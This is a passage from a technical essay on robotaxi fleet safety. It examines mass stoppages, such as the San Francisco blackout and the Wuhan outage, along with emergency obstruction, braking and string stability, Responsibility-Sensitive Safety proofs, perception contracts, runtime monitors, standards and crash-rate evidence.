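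Field crews are another limited resource. Suppose ten crews each need 20 minutes to reach and move a stalled car. Retrieving 63 cars would take them more than two hours, and longer if they are stuck in the same traffic. A plan that relies on crews when remote assistance fails therefore has to allow for crews and remote assistance being overloaded at the same time.

SFCTA reports that Waymo told the hearing the same surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline that emergency workers use to reach the company. The city's emergency department called the hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline, which was supposed to help when a car obstructed an emergency, became least available when the most cars were stuck.

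San Francisco's dispatchers could see what the stalled cars were doing but had no authority over the fleet, much as Austin's school district had video of the violations but couldn't keep the cars away from its buses. California regulates robotaxis at the state level, and its regulators can restrict or suspend a company's permits, as they did with Cruise in 2023, but this is too slow for a blackout that develops over an afternoon.

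According to Mahmood, a recent state law requires companies to respond within 30 seconds and lets emergency workers tell them to keep their cars out of a particular area. Such an order could keep more cars from entering a blacked-out district, but it would not free a car already stopped at a junction there, waiting for an agent to answer.

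## Hazards that arise between robotaxi fleets and other traffic

In the STPA of the mid-block crossing, other traffic was outside the system because the car's designers could not control it. City officials would draw the system boundary around the whole street. The losses they want to prevent include ambulance delays and crashes between other vehicles, and a fleet can contribute to both even if each robotaxi avoids hitting anyone in front of it. Because the cars in a fleet run identical software, many can stop at once. Stopped cars can trap one another and the emergency crews behind them, and sudden braking can endanger the driver behind. A line of cars can also turn a slight slowdown into a jam, even if each car keeps a safe distance from the next.

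### One cause, many stopped cars

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic lanes in Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They provisionally blamed a "system failure". In a video, a traffic officer gave a figure of at least 100 cars, according to the Reuters text in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Apollo Go had about 400 cars in the city according to 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), but more than 1,000 according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so 100 cars would be between about a tenth and a quarter of the fleet.

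The most likely cause is a lost connection, though nobody has confirmed it. The commentary column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping on the spot. In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a passenger said that customer service blamed the network. He was stuck on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides, and after nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder. That fits a lost connection better than a broken part. The company had not published the cause by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

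If the column is right, the cars followed a rule that is tolerable when only one car stops. Other drivers can go around a single stopped vehicle, and a crew can fetch it. But a fault in a shared server makes many cars across the city follow the rule at the same time.

A failure rate per car does not show how likely many cars are to stop at once. Suppose that each car in a fleet of 400 stops in its lane for an hour once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, on average fewer than one car is stopped at any moment, and the chance that ten are stopped at once is about 2 in 100 billion. If all the stops have one shared cause, the whole fleet stops for an hour every 1,000 hours, or about every seven weeks at 20 hours a day. The failure rate per car is the same in both cases, so a safety argument based only on that rate would not distinguish between them.

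The recorded harm in Wuhan was mostly delay and fear. Police said nobody was injured and all passengers got out safely. The 凤凰网科技 column mentions several cases where drivers could not avoid the stopped cars and rear-ended them, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes a clip that appeared to show a collision on a highway. No official count of those crashes has appeared.

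The stoppage also affected passengers' means of getting help. Some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. One man pressed his car's emergency button repeatedly, but the system disconnected him each time, and he reached customer service only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The stoppage probably overloaded the help line, as the San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's hotline.

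Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day and resumed it in August in three outlying districts. Meanwhile, China stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 星岛头条. A draft national standard completed in June would require an ADS to choose a reasonable response by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would address the suspected cause, but the cars would still run identical software, so a fault in the new response could again affect them all. A company could limit how many cars such a fault affects by keeping part of its fleet on the previous release, but any server that both parts depend on would need its own backup.

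### When stopped cars trap other cars

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge was closed, and the neighboring park, the Presidio, has few roads out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars were stranded and that workers had to tow some of them. Waymo referred to "several vehicles". KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours.

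Some of the cars ran out of battery. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic and that some removals took three to four hours. The recovery plan depended on the same roads the cars were blocking. People in the area also lost mobile phone service, which may have cut cars off from remote help. Koopman told ABC7 that Waymo has too few assistants to free 100 cars at once, even with a connection.

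At the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. In SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a resident described how drivers further back slowly realised that the robotaxis were not moving and overtook them one by one. Waiting behind a stopped vehicle is usually safer than crossing into the oncoming lane, so waiting is a reasonable rule for each car. But the second car could not determine that the first would never move unless Waymo sent it that information.

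#### The case for treating the fleet as one system

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed the same pattern in images from the December 2025 blackout, with some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. He argues that this may be difficult if the driving software and remote assistance treat each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. He also speculates that companies are poor at sorting and assigning assistance requests when there are too many for staff to handle.

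An invented example shows how much the order of answers matters. Eight robotaxis stand in a line on a one-lane street, and all have asked for help. One agent takes 30 seconds per answer, and the front car's request is last in the queue. The agent first takes three and a half minutes to answer seven cars that cannot move because the front car blocks them, and the front car moves after four minutes. An agent who could see the cars' positions would answer the front car first and clear the street in about 30 seconds. All eight answers could be correct in both cases.

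Smith has also spent four years asking SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a system that pauses in active traffic to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. The lower classification would matter commercially because a Level 3 system still relies on a person to take over.

#### How much of the jam was Waymo's

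Uber blamed its competitor Waymo for the July 4th traffic in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, reports Uber's figures: at 9 p.m., 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) or less, twice the share on a busy air-show Saturday the previous October. These figures show how bad the traffic was but don't establish its cause, because the two evenings differed in crowds and road closures as well as in stalled robotaxis. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos only one part of a "stew of bad things", which is a fairer reading of the evidence, although he wants the state to consider banning them from the streets during major events.

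A small obstruction can still cause long delays on a night with fireworks. Suppose a street can carry 900 cars an hour and a stalled car closes it for 20 minutes. On an ordinary evening, with 450 cars an hour arriving, 150 cars queue up and the queue clears 20 minutes after the street reopens. With 800 cars an hour arriving, about 270 queue up, and because the street has room for only 100 extra cars an hour, the queue takes more than two and a half hours to clear after the street reopens. Engineers who measured the effect of a stalled robotaxi on an ordinary evening would badly underestimate its effect after the fireworks.

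Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including FIFA World Cup matches. Those events show that crowds alone do not necessarily cause a breakdown. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove through testing that their cars can handle large events, to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, and to share live data with the city.

### Emergency crews

A blocked street is most likely to lead to a death when it delays a fire engine or ambulance. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said that officers had written 31 internal documents about incidents with automated vehicles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Crews had reported engines standing nose to nose with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped. Stopping for a siren is sensible when the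 engine has room to pass, but on a narrow street it would block the engine, so the car has to reverse or turn off the road instead.

Elias did not say what period the 31 documents cover. Without that and the number of emergency runs, they show that obstruction happens but not how often. Human drivers also block fire engines, so a fair comparison would count blocked runs per 1,000 emergency runs for both robotaxis and human drivers. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to report the problem, but Elias said this works only some of the time.

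Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that, the day before San Francisco's March 2026 hearing on the blackout, a Waymo froze across a street in Austin in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route. The article does not report how long the delay lasted or whether it affected any patient. In a more serious claim from August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department reported that stopped Cruise robotaxis had delayed an ambulance carrying a critically injured pedestrian, who then died. The department wrote that the delay contributed to the poor outcome, but Cruise disputed this.

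At the March 2026 hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, said that police had to help move Waymos at four or more junctions during the blackout. She said emergency workers had become "a default roadside assistance", which she considered untenable. Waymo answered that emergency workers had asked to be able to switch off the driving system and move a car, and that it does not want this to become the default. These positions are compatible, because an officer who can move a car clears that street faster, but a company that counts on officers to do so makes its safety argument depend partly on people it does not employ. Connie Chan, a city supervisor, is preparing a fee to recover the cost from companies whose cars get in the way.

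Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that Waymos sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first does not know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Koopman asked in Fortune what would have happened if the blackout had been an earthquake. Thousands of stopped cars could then block rescuers' routes. This hazard is reasonable to plan for, but it is conjecture.

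### Braking and the driver behind

An ADS that brakes hard to protect a person in front of the car can endanger the driver behind, as in hazard H2 at the mid-block crossing. Suppose a human driver is following 18 metres behind a robotaxi, and both are travelling at 15 metres per second. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², the driver stops in time, but if it brakes at 6 m/s², the driver hits it at 26 km/h. That collision may be the better outcome if a child has run into the road, but if the robotaxi has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, the braking causes a crash without protecting anyone.

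Robotaxis sometimes brake hard needlessly. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation that used US workplace injury records to show that dozens of Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered injuries such as whiplash and sprains in 2025. Sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist, was the most common cause. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road. Neither finding shows how often a following driver crashes, because the first covers injuries to people inside the cars and the second covers the software's behaviour.

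*Traffic Accidents with Autonomous Vehicles* (Petrović et al., 2020) compared California collisions involving automated test vehicles with collisions between conventional vehicles. Rear-end collisions made up a larger share of the collisions involving automated vehicles, while side-on and pedestrian collisions made up a smaller share. A larger share does not necessarily mean a higher rate. For example, if human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance and automated cars had 50 over the same distance, with 30 rear-end crashes in each group, the rear-end share would be 30% for human drivers and 60% for automated cars, even though the rate of rear-end crashes was the same.

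Kusano and colleagues (2025), all of Waymo, compared the crash rates per mile of the company's driverless cars and human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The driverless cars had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles at junctions in which an injury was reported. Rear-end crashes did not fall by a statistically significant margin, but no crash type rose by one either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of roughly 65% fewer crashes for Waymo in 2025 combines all crash types, so it cannot show whether risk has moved from one road user to another.

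The two sides disagree about what to count. Defenders of the cars point out that a driver who hits the vehicle in front is usually at fault for following too closely. Insurance data reflect this view. Di Lillo and colleagues (*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, 2024) found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo over 25 million miles than against human drivers. But liability claims measure what the company has to pay for, so a crash in which a human driver hits a robotaxi from behind will mostly show up in that driver's insurance.

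Fault is the wrong test for a hazard analysis because car designers know that drivers follow too closely, and an ADS that brakes for imaginary objects will sometimes do so in front of one of them. Critics therefore have a point even if the law favours the companies. Their case would be stronger with a comparison of how often drivers hit robotaxis and ordinary cars from behind on the same streets at the same hours, including the minor bumps that human drivers seldom report. Companies could supply the rest of the evidence by publishing how often their cars brake hard with nothing in the way.

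### A slowdown that grows along a line of cars

The fourth mechanism does not require sudden braking. A line of cars is string stable if a change of speed at the front does not grow as it passes from car to car, however long the line is. If the line is not string stable, light braking at the front can lead to a full stop far behind.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is the simplest example. A common rule sets the car's acceleration as

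acceleration = k₁ × (gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

T is the time gap, the number of seconds the car should stay behind the one ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed.

To test the rule, engineers suppose that the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular ripple with frequency ω. The follower's speed then ripples at the same frequency. Working through the equation shows that the ripple does not grow if

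ω² + k₁ × (k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2) ≥ 0.

This must hold for every frequency. Slow ripples, for which ω² is close to zero, are the hardest case, so the condition for string stability is

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

The table shows results for three time gaps, with k₁ = 0.2 per second squared and k₂ = 0.4 per second. The last column assumes cars 5 metres long travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

| Time gap | k₁T² + 2k₂T | Worst growth per car | A 1 m/s ripple, 20 cars back | Cars per lane per hour |
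|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 1.25 | 6% | 3.2 m/s | 2,600 |
| 1.5 s | 1.65 | 1.4% | 1.3 m/s | 2,200 |
| 1.8 s | 2.09 | None | No more than 1 m/s | 1,800 |

At 1.2 seconds, the ripple would be as large as the cars' own speed after about 60 cars, so traffic would stop somewhere before that. No pair of cars is close to colliding when this begins, and a test of one car following another would show a speed change of a few centimetres per second. The formula ignores a real car's response delay, which makes the condition harder to meet.

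A larger time gap fixes the problem but fits fewer cars on the road. A stronger response to speed differences also fixes it, but makes the ride rougher and the car more reactive to sensor noise. Engineers can still divide this hazard among components, because the whole line is stable, whatever its length, if every car satisfies the stability condition. They had to study the line to find that condition, but afterwards they can check it one car at a time.

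Traffic is string stable if a slowdown does not grow as it passes back from car to car. Human drivers do not meet this condition. In *Traffic Jams without Bottlenecks*, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) asked 22 people to drive around a 230-metre circle at a steady 30 km/h. A jam soon formed and travelled backwards around the ring, although nothing blocked the way. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter and colleagues (2021) tested seven 2018 models and found that none was string stable. In a line of identical cars, a slowdown of about 10 km/h at the front grew to about 40 km/h, at which point the last car's system switched off.

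Automated cars can also damp stop-and-go waves in traffic. In *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Stern and colleagues repeated a ring-road experiment with one controlled car among about 20 human drivers. The car held a steadier speed and let the gap ahead of it open and close. The waves faded, and fuel use fell by up to about 40%. The ring makes the method look more effective than it would be on roads where drivers can overtake or cut into the gap.

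In a larger trial in November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers ran 100 cars with modified cruise control in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé et al., 2025) estimates that traffic near the controlled cars used 15 to 20% less energy. The trial did not assign the surrounding drivers at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. None of these experiments involved robotaxis, and none measured crashes. On city streets, traffic lights break up lines of cars before a ripple can travel far, so the mechanism matters mainly for fleets that use motorways.

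### Larger fleets

As robotaxis become a larger share of traffic, the four mechanisms change in different ways. Suppose robotaxis are spread at random among other cars. When a shared fault stops them all, they block a two-lane road wherever two of them are side by side. Rear-end risk from unexpected braking depends mostly on how often a human driver follows a robotaxi.

| Robotaxis' share of traffic | Neighbours that are both robotaxis | Robotaxi followed by a human driver |
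|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 9% |

Increasing robotaxis' share of traffic tenfold, from 2% to 20%, makes a closed road a hundred times more common. San Francisco has jams even at today's small share, partly because robotaxis are not spread at random but gather where the passengers are, as they did in the Presidio. The braking problem, by contrast, should peak when about half the traffic is automated and then shrink, since a robotaxi behind another can react faster than a person and might receive a warning by radio. People may also learn to leave robotaxis more room.

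Robotaxis could damp or amplify traffic waves, because the growth factors of successive cars multiply. If each human driver enlarges a ripple of a given frequency by 3%, nine of them enlarge it by about 30%. A tenth car that shrinks the ripple by a quarter more than cancels this growth, so one well-designed car in ten could be enough at that frequency. If the tenth car instead follows closely to save space and enlarges the ripple by another 6%, it makes the wave worse. A fleet-wide update could switch thousands of cars from damping waves to amplifying them overnight, and no test of a single car against its own safe distance would detect the change.

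## How safety arguments combine component and whole-vehicle evidence

The condition for string stability protects a whole line of traffic, but each car can meet it separately. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, applies the same idea to collisions. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned five common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas and proved that no cars collide if every car follows the rules. The proof reduces a property of traffic to requirements on individual cars, but it rests on assumptions that engineers have to support with other evidence.

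### The minimum following distance

RSS sets the gap between two cars by considering a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone expects, while the car behind speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes only gently. The minimum gap is

gap = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car and r the response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than B.

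Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for r, and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the formula gives:

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car during the response time, at steady speed | 4.5 m |
| Extra distance if it speeds up | 0.1 m |
| Rear car braking from 15.6 m/s | 30.4 m |
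| Less the front car's braking distance | −14.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 20.9 m |

The choice of values determines how much traffic a road can carry. If the rear car had to allow for a front car that stops instantly, it would need a gap of 35 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 1,350 cars an hour at this speed instead of 2,100. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

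### Why nobody crashes if everybody obeys

The first step of the proof covers two cars in one lane. In the bad case, the front car brakes harder than the rear car, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. The formula keeps the gap above zero at both moments.

The second step extends this to a whole journey. The cars start at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must brake, and the first step guarantees that it will not hit the front car before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The argument then repeats, as in the valid form of the circular assume-guarantee rule.

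On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS requires each car to respond in whichever direction became unsafe last, by braking or by ending its sideways movement. A car surrounded by others works out its response to each separately and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

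This version of the proof covers roads whose lanes all follow the same course. At junctions, the response to one car can contradict the response to another, so RSS needs further definitions of who has priority. Hasuo notes that each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and that the number of scenarios is huge.

He also observed in 2022 that the proofs existed only on paper, where human errors can go unnoticed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gave a machine-checked proof for cars travelling one behind another, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

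### What the proof assumes

| Assumption | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| Perception reports every relevant road user, with the right position and speed | It misses a car or overstates its speed |
| The front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s² | It runs into a stationary lorry |
| Other drivers follow the rules | Somebody cuts in too closely |
| The rear car can brake at 4 m/s² within 0.3 seconds | The road is icy |
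| A proven rule covers the scene | The car meets a junction nobody has analysed |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car cannot always avoid a crash, since a car hemmed in by others cannot escape if they swerve into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash. Their rules also require a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

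Like legal fault, responsibility under RSS is narrower than safety. A robotaxi that brakes needlessly, but within the expected limit, is not responsible if the driver behind hits it. Complying with RSS is therefore good evidence for claims about the planner's conduct but weaker evidence that the fleet causes no extra crashes.

### Perception contracts

RSS assumes that perception's measurements are correct. A perception contract replaces this assumption with a limit on how large the measurement errors can be while the controller still keeps the car safe. Engineers derive the limit from the controller and then test perception against it.

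Suppose that the rear car in the example keeps a measured gap of 23.8 metres instead of 20.9. The extra 2.9 metres allow for errors in the measured gap, in the front car's speed, or in both:

| Perception overstates the gap by up to | and the front car's speed by up to |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.4 m/s |

A detector that meets any row of the table at every moment satisfies the contract. Errors in the other direction, such as reporting the front car as closer than it is, only make the ride less comfortable and use more road space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also separate errors that affect safety from those that affect comfort, whereas an average detection score combines them.

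The contract links a component test to a claim about the vehicle, a link that the safety case template with the YOLOv3 example lacked. Engineers can compare a detector's reports with true positions in recorded drives and count how often it breaks the contract. But the count applies only to the weather and roads in the recordings. The contract also needs a separate time limit for cars the detector misses entirely, because a missed car has no measured gap.

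No detector will always meet such a contract, so the argument needs a failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They aim for one death per billion hours and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. The arithmetic is plausible if the subsystems are independent. Two subsystems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and 95,000 hours without a failure would support each rate. But if 1% of each subsystem's failures had a cause that made both fail, they would fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times the target rate.

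The empirical evidence for perception contracts is indirect. Hasuo cites two methods for making RSS rules tolerate perception errors, but does not report how they perform on the road. Schreier and colleagues found that detection scores track collisions better when nearby objects count for more. This suggests that it is right to concentrate on the errors that matter for control, but they did not test a contract. A direct test would run a vehicle through the same scenes with each of two detectors that have the same average score, only one of which meets the contract.

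### Monitors that check assumptions on the road

Engineers can also have the car check assumptions as it drives. Hasuo recommends the simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller, possibly a learned network, normally drives the car while a decision module checks the RSS distances. When a gap is about to fall below the minimum, the module hands control to a baseline controller, which carries out the RSS response and is simple enough to analyse. The advanced controller can resume when the gap is safe again.

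With this design, engineers can prove that the car keeps its distance without proving anything about the network. Where no RSS rule covers the scene, the network keeps driving, so even an incomplete list of rules helps. Like any override layer, the decision module has to suit the network it supervises and may miss the same things the network misses.

A monitor can check road grip in advance, but it can detect some other broken assumptions only as they happen. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car brakes gently at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at 17 km/h. If a monitor detects the harder braking within half a second and triggers braking at 6 m/s², the rear car stops about 5 metres short.

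A missed pedestrian is harder to monitor because the car has no direct signal that it missed someone. Schubert and colleagues describe indirect measures, such as how much the outputs of several versions of a network differ, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed. They also cite work that starts from the safety case and attaches a measurement to each assumption, so that the company can see when one stops holding.

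Monitors can prevent harm, but tests of them have given mixed results. The subsystem monitors in the 2009 vehicle experiment missed some violations, and the monitor of a driving model's stated reasons missed five of 26 mismatches. A safety argument needs the monitors' rates of misses and false alarms in the scenes where it relies on them.

### What the standards require

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed in 2017 that a car with no electronic faults could still crash if it made bad driving decisions, and that no standard covered those decisions. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 did not fill this gap, but ISO 21448 addressed it in 2022. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products.

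| Rules | Component level | Vehicle level | Interactions that manufacturers must consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Four levels of strictness; limits on random hardware failures; a controlled process for software | Risk rating at the start, validation in the vehicle at the end | Faults that spread or share a cause, where the design relies on independence |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of sensors and algorithms that work as designed | Tests in known hazardous scenes and a search for unknown ones | Conditions on the road that expose those limits; foreseeable misuse by people |
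| UL 4600 | Evidence for each claim, without a fixed list of tests | A safety case for the vehicle's whole life, with measurements in service | Between the ADS and people inside and outside the vehicle |
| UN rules of 2026 | Credible simulation tools | Audited safety management, a safety case, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring in service | Between the ADS and its users |

The independence analysis in ISO 26262 is the most specific of these requirements, and it would reveal a shared power supply. It would not necessarily reveal the rule that kept the fallback layer from acting while the planner braked gently, since neither part had a fault. An ISO 21448 analysis should consider such a case, but the engineers would still have to think of the pedestrian who turns back.

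The UN's June 2026 rules consist of two instruments. The first, global technical regulation No. 26, is one that countries carry into their own rules. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years. The second, draft UN Regulation No. 185, provides for formal approval of vehicles and was not yet in force in November 2026. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it would do so a month after the vote.

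UN News also reports that an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Late amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to record the limits of each simulation tool and describe how the system responds to failures, including through redundancy and diverse systems. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists interactions between the ADS and its users, but does not mention interactions among cars in a fleet. How assessors interpret the broader safety management duties may therefore determine whether a manufacturer has to analyse a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

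US federal guidance on these matters is voluntary. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating it, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments close a year later.

### What crash records add and miss

Crash records include every interaction that ended in a crash, even those that no engineer thought of. The latest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published on 23 July 2026, reports that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

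Companies report scrapes that human drivers would not, so the researchers had to adjust the data before making the comparison. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, they had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. From the descriptions, they judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police. Those crashes included 64 involving Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

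With only 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

The research paper *Rise of the machines* also has evidence on the worry that robotaxis provoke collisions from behind. It reports that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, and hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often. Sudden braking may still cause some crashes, but it did not raise the rate of rear-end collisions above that of human drivers.

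Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors. The data also end in December 2024, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public and before the software releases of 2025 and 2026. Waymo's own comparison covers 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025, more than three times the distance, but the company conducts it itself. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

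Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision, such as a delayed ambulance, and hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

### A rare hazard inside a good average

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be more dangerous to one group of people. For example, if a fleet's robotaxis meet a closed work zone once every 10,000 miles, drive into one in every 100, and hit a worker in one of every 20 they enter, the fleet hits a worker once every 20 million miles. These figures are invented, but the crash rates below come from the IIHS study.

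| | Without the hazard | With the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Reduction compared with human drivers | 68% | 67% |
| Workers hit in 50 million miles, on average | 0 | 2.5 |
| Work zones entered in 50 million miles, on average | 0 | 50 |

The overall crash rate barely changes. If human drivers hit a worker once every 200 million miles, the fleet would hit workers ten times as often as they do while crashing 67% less often overall. The fleet would also have an 8% chance of driving the 50 million miles without hitting a worker, in which case the hazard would not appear in the crash record.

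A company can find the hazard sooner by recording each time a car enters a closed work zone, rather than waiting for somebody to be hurt. The cars do this about once every million miles, so 3 million miles would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one entry, as the last row of the table shows. But the company has to know that these entries are worth recording, which takes a hazard analysis or an earlier mistake.

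### Flooded roads

In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo's safety argument evidently depended on its cars avoiding water they could not cross, and the update did not ensure that everywhere.

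When heavy rain reached San Francisco in November, Waymos had the opposite problem. They blocked junctions, one stopped in a flooded crosswalk, and the company paused its service in the city. Engadget describes the cars as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through water. Waymo has not said whether the earlier update contributed. A car that becomes more cautious about water could endanger its passenger less but block the street for an ambulance. To test a flooding fix, engineers therefore need to count both cars that enter deep water and cars that stop where they should not.

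Other companies have had similar gaps. Engadget reports that Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July after one failed to identify smoke and drove into an active emergency.

### Construction zones and the freeway restriction

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past ramp closures and into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May 2026. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its recall report described more than a dozen such entries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo resumed freeway rides in July.

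On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars still serve city streets, and it is still testing on freeways outside California with trained staff behind the wheel.

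Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 closure and no car hit anything. Waymo has emphasised this and called the episodes largely isolated. The DMV instead acted on a hazard in the STPA sense, which is the sounder basis here because workers on a closed road have good reason not to expect traffic.

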